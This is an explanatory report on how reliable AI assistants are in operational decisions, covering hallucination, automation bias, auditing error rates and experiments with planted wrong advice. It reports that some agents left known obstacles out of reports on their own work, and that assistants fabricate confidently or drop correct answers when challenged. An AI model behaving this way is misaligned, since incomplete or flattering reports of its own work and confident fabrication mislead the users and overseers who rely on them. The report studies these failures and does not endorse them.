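# Checking AI Assistants' Answers in Operational Decisions: How Reliable They Are and How Users Catch Their Errors

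## What it means to rely on an assistant that is usually right

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions, drafts documents or carries out tasks on request. It is built on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. Clinics, police forces, intelligence units and offices use assistants for operational decision support, where the output informs a decision that soon leads to action, such as a prescription, a police order or the boarding of a ship. Most of the output is right, but some is wrong, and the errors read just like the rest.

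An assistant can condense a long case file into a page, answer a question with citations to documents, or recommend an action. Some assistants, usually called agents, carry out a task in many steps and then report on what they did. In principle, a person is responsible for each of these outputs, such as the doctor who signs the prescription or the officer who gives the order. That person is often the only one who checks the output, and typically uses the assistant because they lack the time to do the whole job by hand.

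Checking, or verification, here means any step by which a user tests an output against something other than how convincing it sounds. Opening the cited document or telephoning the port counts, but rereading the answer does not. In October 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including the preparation of court statements. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) links the instruction to concerns about accuracy and provenance, the record of where a statement came from and whether an AI produced it.

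### Why true and false statements come out in the same tone

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or that the sources don't support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how hallucinations arise, and it follows the two stages of model training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns what text looks like. It rarely gets spelling or grammar wrong because they follow patterns, but nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that generating true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones, because any generator can be used as a sorter by counting a sentence as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The generator must therefore make mistakes where no sorter could do well. For facts without a pattern, the error rate after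 this stage should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Models guess instead of answering "I don't know" partly because of the second stage of training, in which developers tune the model and measure it on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold and deduct points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a guess would raise the score on average only if it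 was more than 90% likely to be right.

The even tone comes partly from how models are tuned. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so tuning rewards a confident fabrication over an admission of doubt. The tone also comes directly from the training text. A model that has learned to write like an encyclopedia seldom hedges, because encyclopedias seldom do. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2 XL, an old and small model that never went through the second stage of training. Invented history scored about two and a half times as high as real history on an internal measure of how unexpected a text is. The model therefore responded differently to the two internally, but phrases such as "not sure" or "perhaps" were no more common in its output for invented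 history.

Later models do hedge, but their hedges are hard to interpret. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same hedging word reflected substantially different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. For example, "probably" may not mean the same thing in an answer about drug doses as in one about shipping routes.

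Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Much of the dispute is about whether declining to answer counts as a failure. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who needs an assistant to handle unfamiliar questions, because a system that declines most of them is of little use.

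### Why retrieving documents helps without curing the problem

Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and write the answer with the relevant passages in view. They invent facts less often this way, but *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) stresses that they still do it, and that nothing in the writing marks the false part. Two of the paper's examples show small, specific and plausible errors. In one, the source text reports that a woman could receive 15 years in prison. The generated summary repeats this correctly but adds that police arrested her on March 26, a date with no support in the source. In the other, the source directs the reader to the "Web browser section" of a settings page, but the answer directs the reader to the "Default browser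 section".

An assistant that searches for sources before answering can still go wrong in several ways. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) notes that the search may return outdated or irrelevant material. Passages can also be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, or contradict each other. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these systems, lists both causes and cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools. Even when the search returns the right passage, a model can make a claim that conflicts with it, according to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026). When the search fails, the model still has an incentive to guess. In agents, a false statement in an early step can also become the input to later steps.

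A summary can match its source documents and still be wrong, for example if it accurately repeats a false customs declaration. It can also omit something the decision needs, and a reader who compares every sentence of the summary with its source will not find the omission.

### The four cases

In a hypothetical case, a duty officer at a coastguard station has a 60-page cargo file on an approaching ship and an assistant's one-page summary. According to the summary, the ship carries no dangerous goods. The officer can accept this and let the ship proceed, or reject it and send an inspection team.

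| | Officer accepts the summary | Officer rejects the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary right** (no dangerous goods in the file) | The ship passes without delay | Underreliance: the team spends a morning on a harmless ship |
| **Summary wrong** (page 41 lists lithium batteries) | Overreliance: the ship docks without precautions | The officer catches the error |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Both terms describe behavior, while trust is a feeling. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns against using trust and reliance as measures of each other, because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

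The table gives two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose the officer reads 200 summaries, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong, and rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The detection rate is then 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the false rejection rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) scores people similarly, counting missed errors as overreliance and needless doubt about error-free output as underreliance.

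Neither rate means much alone, since an officer who rejected every summary would detect every error. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. An officer who accepted every summary without reading it would be correct 180 times out of 200, and the careful officer above is correct 183 times, even though the careful officer caught 12 dangerous mistakes and the other caught none.

Some researchers want a more detailed scheme that also records what the person thought before seeing the advice. Someone who reads the file, finds no dangerous goods and then sees a summary with the same conclusion has not relied on the summary. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. This works well in a laboratory, but the duty officer usually has no earlier opinion, because the summary was meant to replace reading the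 file. The simpler table therefore fits the job better.

Underreliance gets less attention than it should. Of those 22 experiments, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that underreliance can be just as harmful as overreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, people missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct.

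### Where the idea of automation bias came from

Worry about overreliance predates language models and comes largely from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and three quarters did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake.

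By 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use a machine's signals as a mental shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing evidence themselves. The two kinds are errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a laboratory study that measured how often people miss events a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six.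 Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it. The aid improved total performance but introduced a new kind of mistake, and roughly the same is true of AI assistants now. The students followed the aid when it was wrong even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%.

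Professionals made such errors too. Aviation Today (2000) reports a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had been told beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared, so a person's own account of having checked is rather weak evidence that they did.

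Researchers still dispute why people behave this way. One explanation is that following the prompt takes less effort than looking at the gauges. Another is that people wrongly assume the machine is superior. Jovchevski and colleagues draw a corresponding distinction between weak automation bias, where the person never looks at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, where the person looks and defers to the machine anyway. The distinction matters in practice because getting people to open the file helps only with the weak form. The students' low estimates of the aid's reliability fit the effort explanation better, but Skitka also found that those who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

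Experience offers limited protection against complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely when other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

### From one alarm to many claims

The cockpit aid gave one prompt at a time, and the pilot could check it against a gauge on the same screen. An assistant's summary may contain thirty claims, with reasons and citations attached. If each claim had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, all thirty would be right only about 55% of the time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that older measures don't suit this kind of output, because they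 assume a single recommendation that is right or wrong and that a person accepts or rejects. A user can accept or reject each claim in a summary separately, for example by accepting the cargo list but doubting the dates, and the errors that matter most are those that would change the decision.

The contrary evidence is also harder to reach. For the duty officer, it is on page 41 of a file that the summary was meant to replace. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if such evidence was within the person's reach, and they exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. By that standard, an officer who has two minutes to check sixty pages is not biased in accepting a wrong summary. The fault lies with whoever decided that such a review counted as a check.

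Reasons and citations also make an assistant's answers harder to judge, because they look like the evidence a careful reader would ask for. Assistants produce text faster than anyone can check it, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that users tend to treat fluency and length as signs of accuracy. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining ones to be harder to spot, because the text around them will be more convincing.

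Unlike an alarm, which does not change when a pilot doubts it, a conversational assistant may well withdraw a correct answer when a user challenges it. A duty officer who types "are you sure?" can therefore turn a correct summary into a wrong one without checking anything.

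## Measuring how often the assistant is wrong

To decide how closely to check an assistant, a user needs to know roughly how often it makes mistakes and what kind. Developers and independent testers publish many error rates, but few apply to a particular office's files and questions. An office can measure its own rate with an audit, in which experts compare a sample of the assistant's output with the sources.

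### Claims, answers and decisions

The meaning of an error rate depends on the unit it counts. The unit can be a single claim (such as "the ship carries no dangerous goods"), a whole answer or report, or a decision that someone bases on the report.

Small error rates per claim add up over a whole report, as in the thirty-claim summary above. A report with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. The same assistant could therefore be truthfully described as 98% accurate or as making a mistake in a third of its reports. If a report has n independent claims and each is right with probability p, the chance that all are right is pⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − pⁿ. The table gives that chance for reports of different lengths.

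| Chance that each claim is right | 5 claims | 20 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 70% |
| 99.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |

Raising accuracy per claim from 98% to 99.5% cuts the share of 20-claim reports that contain an error from about a third to about a tenth. For 95% of such reports to be free of errors, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

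The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but in real reports they often cluster, because one misread table can spoil four figures. At 98% accuracy per claim, a 20-claim report contains 0.4 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only one report in ten would contain any. Counting faulty reports directly is therefore safer than calculating their number from the accuracy per claim.

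Many errors, such as a wrong postal code for the shipping agent, would not change what a duty officer does. If one error in ten matters to the decision, a 20-claim report has about a 4% chance of containing one that does. The officer needs this rate most, but it is the hardest to estimate because such errors are rare and only someone who knows the job can identify them. Reviewers can measure all three rates in one pass if they mark each wrong claim and note whether it would have changed the decision.

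### Six kinds of error

A single total also doesn't show what kinds of errors an assistant makes, and different kinds need different checks. The examples below continue the coastguard case.

| Kind of error | Example | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A port call that appears nowhere in the file | Look for any source for the claim |
| Misread source | "No lithium batteries", where the file lists them | Compare the claim with the passage |
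| Omission | No mention of the batteries on page 41 | Read the file first, then look for each important fact in the summary |
| Outdated information | A cargo list that the shipper has since replaced | Check the date and version of the source |
| Wrong inference from true facts | "The ship loaded nothing", because it stayed in port for only two hours | Work through the reasoning |
| Incomplete report by an agent | "Port records checked", although one database was offline | Compare the report with a log of the agent's actions |

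Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and found differing definitions, based on fabricated content, factual errors, conflict with the source, faulty reasoning or false citations. They conclude that these differences make it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. Two competent auditors could find different hallucination rates in the same report, so an office should write down its definition before it starts counting.

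Faulty reasoning may account for a large share of an assistant's errors. Heydari and Alavi cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who attributed more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning and the rest to gaps in knowledge. If that holds elsewhere, many errors will remain even when an assistant has better documents. Omissions can be common too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, including how long the patient had had symptoms.

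When an agent reports on its own work, the user often has no source document to compare the report with. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announces two models that can carry out long tasks. It acknowledges that, in two tests, these models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats a line from the accompanying safety document that describes the obstacles as "known", which suggests that the agent had met the problem and left it out of the report. Because every sentence in such a report can be true, a reviewer needs the log of what the agent did to find the omission.

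### How to audit a sample

An audit starts with a list of everything the assistant produced over a period, such as the last three months, and the auditor draws a random sample from it. Examples that colleagues remember tend to be the spectacular failures, while a vendor's demonstration probably favors successes. If the most dangerous cases are rare, the auditor can sample them more heavily and correct for it afterwards. For instance, if 5% of cargo files involve dangerous goods, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten. The auditor could instead draw 100 from that group and 100 from the rest, then weight the two error rates by 5% and 95% to get the overall rate.

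People who know the subject then compare each output with its source. Checking the summary against the file reveals invented and misread facts, and checking the file against the summary reveals omissions. At least two reviewers should judge each item separately, because they will sometimes disagree. It also helps to mix in documents that people wrote, without telling the reviewers which are which, because an office needs a human baseline to tell whether the assistant makes more mistakes than the staff did before. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes an audit of this kind, in which 22 senior physicians compared human and AI summaries of 100 randomly chosen hospital stays.

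Reviewers should also grade how serious each error is, ideally on a scale fixed in advance and tied to the decision. For a coastguard station, three grades might be enough: no effect, delay, and danger to people.

The result should include an interval as well as a percentage. In the coastguard example, 20 of the 200 summaries were wrong, which is 10%, but another 200 would have given a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 7% to 15%, expresses this uncertainty. The method used to calculate it gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many summaries. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of a clinic tool in Nairobi, reports hallucinations in 3.4% of 1,469 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 4.5%.

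Even if an audit finds no errors, the true error rate may be above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 checks with no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 checks. An office that adopts an assistant after finding no errors in 30 files has shown only that the assistant's error rate is probably below 10%.

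Both calculations assume that the checks are independent and that reviewers notice every error. An auditor learns less from twenty claims in one report than from one claim in each of twenty reports, so it is better to count reports than claims. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 100 clean checks doubles to about 6%.

### Two audits of medical summaries

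*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest manual audits. The researchers used GPT-4, an old model by current standards, to turn transcripts of mock primary care consultations into clinical notes. They tested 18 set-ups with different prompts and processing steps, and produced 25 notes with each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

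Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of these were major. The most common kind was fabrication, with 82 cases. Another 56 negated something clinically relevant, and most of these were in the treatment plan, where they contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. The notes wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major.

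The two percentages have different denominators, which makes omissions look less common than they were. The average note contained about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues consider hallucinations more likely to cause harm, because 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is a fair reading for any single error, but across all the notes, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A reviewer who looked only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

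The overall rates also average over good and bad set-ups. A set-up in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while one with a carefully structured prompt produced 9. Another produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 12% of notes. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same consultations they used for testing, so results on new consultations could well be worse.

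Clinicians wrote one batch of notes themselves for comparison, and reviewers found slightly more hallucinations in them but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI and were trying to improve its product, so an outside replication would be useful. The doctors received £5 per note, or about £4,500 for two reviews of all 450, which many organizations could afford. But £5 covers little of a doctor's time, and reviewers who hurried through a transcript of about 110 sentences may have missed some errors.

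The second audit, a preprint posted by Bodanki and colleagues in August 2026, covered Epic IP Insights, an assistant in use at hospitals that summarizes patients' records within the hospital's own software. The study used 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. Bodanki's team built an automated detector that splits a summary into small factual statements and judges each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

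Yesil Science calls the flagged statements fabricated, which goes further than the evidence. The researchers checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries, and it disagreed with them on about nine of the 295 statements. If the detector is wrong equally often elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all its mistakes are false alarms, to about 15%, if they are all misses. Five summaries are too few to show which kind of mistake is more common, and running the same detector on 40,000 statements doesn't correct its bias.

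The hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions. The assistant drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. That could be sensible selection, since hospital records are repetitive, or the summaries could have left out important facts. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. An auditor therefore has to examine the version the clinician read, because a new one may contain different errors.

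It would be easy to conclude from the two headline figures that the hospital assistant is eight times less reliable than GPT-4 was. The studies do not support this, because they measured different things:

- **Unit.** Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, while Bodanki and colleagues counted smaller statements. "Three days of chest pain, no fever, takes aspirin" is one sentence but at least three statements, so a single mistake makes the whole sentence wrong but only a third of the statements. Counting by sentence would probably raise the hospital's figure, which means that the choice of unit does not explain the gap.
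- **Judge.** Doctors decided what counted as a hallucination in one study and software did in the other, possibly by a stricter standard.
- **Task.** GPT-4 summarized one short mock conversation at a time. The hospital assistant had to select from real patients' records, which is probably harder.

To rank the two systems, someone would have to run both on the same records, with the same reviewers and the same definition.

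### Why a benchmark score does not transfer

Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on many topics. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second highest. Yet Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol's was 55%.

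These rates measure how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. They do not mean that more than half of the models' answers were wrong. Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of such questions and declined to answer about 41%. If a model answered 60% of all questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 59% of the rest, it would be wrong on about 24% of all questions and decline about 16%. Of the answers it gave, 28% would be wrong. That last figure matters most to a user who sees only the answers. It depends on the share of questions the model answers correctly, which could be much higher or lower for questions from the user's own work.

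Another figure, also called a hallucination rate, is more than ten times smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the earlier model, reports 4.2% on an internal benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the published rate for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

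Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test items. With 120 items, a rate of 4.2% would have an interval from about 2% to 9%, and the change to 2% could be due to chance. With 12,000 items, the interval would run from about 3.9% to 4.6%, and the change would need another explanation.

The software around a model can change its score by more than chance does. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, with an especially capable set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard ones. OpenAI states in its announcement that the scores it reports are the highest the model reached at any level of effort (the amount of computation it spends on a problem), and that the test conditions may differ slightly from the product. An office that uses the same model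 at a cheaper setting, with its own instructions and document search, is in effect using a different system from the one tested.

Reliability can also vary between tasks within one tool. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes an assistant for nurses in several Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened its instructions and had nurses confirm every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept it for summarizing findings from radiology and examination reports, where it appeared more reliable. They give no error rates for either task, but a single score for the whole tool would have hidden this difference.

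Benchmarks are still useful for shortlisting models, and a model that guesses less often when it lacks the answer is a better candidate for work where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. The chosen system then needs a local audit, and another after each change of model. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. An office that used it to answer such questions and looked only at the overall score would have expected an improvement.

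## Working out what the errors do to decisions

An audit measures how often an assistant is wrong, but the assistant's effect on decisions also depends on the user. A wrong answer does no extra harm if the user would have made the same mistake alone. Users who ignore an accurate assistant get little benefit from it. A short formula combines these effects to estimate roughly when an assistant improves decisions.

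### A formula for final accuracy

Let a be the share of cases the assistant gets right, and h the share the user would get right alone. Let u be the user's false rejection rate and d the detection rate. After rejecting an output, the user decides without it.

A decision can then turn out right in three ways. The user may accept a right output, which happens in a(1 − u) of all cases. The user may reject a right output but reach the right answer anyway, which adds a·u·h. Or the user may notice a wrong output and then find the right answer, which adds (1 − a)·d·h. The sum is:

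final accuracy = a(1 − u) + a·u·h + (1 − a)·d·h

Suppose a user working alone is right 80% of the time, and when checking an assistant rejects 5% of right outputs and notices 16% of wrong ones, the rate reviewers achieved in one test. Over 10,000 decisions, an assistant with 90% accuracy gives 9,000 right outputs. The user accepts 8,550 of these and rejects 450, but still decides correctly in 360 of the rejected cases, which makes 8,910 correct decisions. The user also notices 160 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and corrects 128 of them. The total is 9,038 correct decisions, or about 90%, compared with 8,000 without the assistant.

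With an assistant that is right only 75% of the time, the same user makes 7,745 correct decisions, or about 77%, and would do better alone. To get back to 80%, the user would have to notice about 29% of the wrong outputs. That figure comes from setting the formula equal to h and solving for d:

d = [h − a(1 − u + u·h)] / [(1 − a)·h] = (0.80 − 0.7425) / 0.20 ≈ 0.29

The table repeats the calculation for other assistants, with the same user.

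| Assistant's accuracy | Final accuracy if the user notices 16% of errors | Final accuracy if the user notices 50% of errors | Detection rate that matches the user alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 64% |
| 75% | 77% | 84% | 29% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 0% |
| 97% | 96% | 97% | 0% |

Once the assistant's accuracy passes about 81%, it helps this user even if the user never notices an error.

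Checking can also slightly reduce accuracy when the assistant is very accurate. If the assistant is 97% accurate and the user detects 16% of its errors, final accuracy is 96.4%, because the user corrects fewer errors than they introduce by rejecting right answers. Checking raises accuracy only if the ratio of the detection rate to the false rejection rate, d/u, is greater than a(1 − h) / [(1 − a)h]. For this user, the detection rate must be more than twice the false rejection rate when the assistant is 90% accurate, and about eight times as high when it is 97% accurate.

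The formula counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes often differ in how much harm they do. A duty officer who misses a cargo of lithium batteries can do far more harm than one who has a harmless ship inspected. A check that slightly lowers accuracy can therefore still be worthwhile if it catches the dangerous mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the user is equally likely to be right in every case, but people and assistants often struggle with the same difficult cases. Suppose the user, working alone, would be right in 90% of the cases that the 75% assistant gets right, but in only 50% of those it gets wrong. The user's accuracy without the assistant is still 80% overall, but the share of the assistant's errors that the user must detect to break even rises from 29% to 43%.

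The formula also treats u and d as fixed, although people may check less as an assistant improves. This has a limited effect on average accuracy, because a user who accepted everything from the 90% assistant would still be right 90% of the time, but nobody would catch the dangerous errors. Finally, the formula assumes that the assistant answers before the user decides. A tool that comments on a decision the user has already made needs a different calculation, which the Kenyan clinics below illustrate.

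### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers who measure how people respond to wrong advice usually plant the errors themselves, so that they know which outputs are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

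Physicians who received AI recommendations containing errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team later tested using warning colors to prompt physicians to be more careful.

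These averages cover all six cases, so they dilute the effect of the three wrong recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians given wrong advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. That is a large drop from 90.5%, but the user in the worked example ends up right in only 13% of such cases. Some physicians presumably avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT. The trial had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether a flawed assistant was worse than none.

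Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) did include such a group in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They gave 111 medical students 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. Solan (2026) reports in *Study* that the students answered 21% of the questions correctly without an explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. The two-point gain was not statistically significant, but the twelve-point loss was.

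Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations did more harm than correct ones did good. The result is hard to generalize, because students without explanations scored 21%, about what guessing would give on questions with five options. The students had little accuracy to lose, so the twelve-point drop understates the influence of the misleading explanations. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, while the same option made up 25% of wrong answers in the group without explanations. As a share of all answers, that is about 64% against 20%. Correct explanations had oddly little influence by comparison. Perhaps they pointed less plainly to an option, in which case the asymmetry reflects these explanations more than a general difference between true and false advice.

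Correct and misleading explanations both raised the students' average confidence, from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. In the misleading group, students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so asking them how sure they felt would not have identified the mistakes.

The largest of these experiments come from the Wharton School. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

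In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to the rest. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles it was instructed to get right and 31.5% of those it was instructed to get wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their false rejection rate when they consulted it was therefore about 7% and their detection rate about 20%, not far from the figures in the worked example.

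The chatbot was wrong about half of the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without. Those with access also overestimated how well they had done, with average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

The other two experiments changed the conditions. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, people solved 32.6% of puzzles without the chatbot, compared with 46.9% with no limit. People who consulted the chatbot at least twice still solved 71.3% under the limit when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. In the last experiment, some people were paid for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without payment or feedback rejected 20.0%.

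Payment and feedback also raised people's accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. As a result, a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their accuracy more, by about 19 points compared with 12. The formula predicts this, because a more capable user can lose more accuracy by following a wrong answer and needs a better assistant to benefit at all.

### Experts and lay users

Experts usually resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but it can still mislead them often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and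 from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

A later study found that expertise had a much stronger effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the research, which Xu and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a beginner treats it as part of the evidence. Physicians deferred more, however, when they saw the AI's answer before forming their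 own view.

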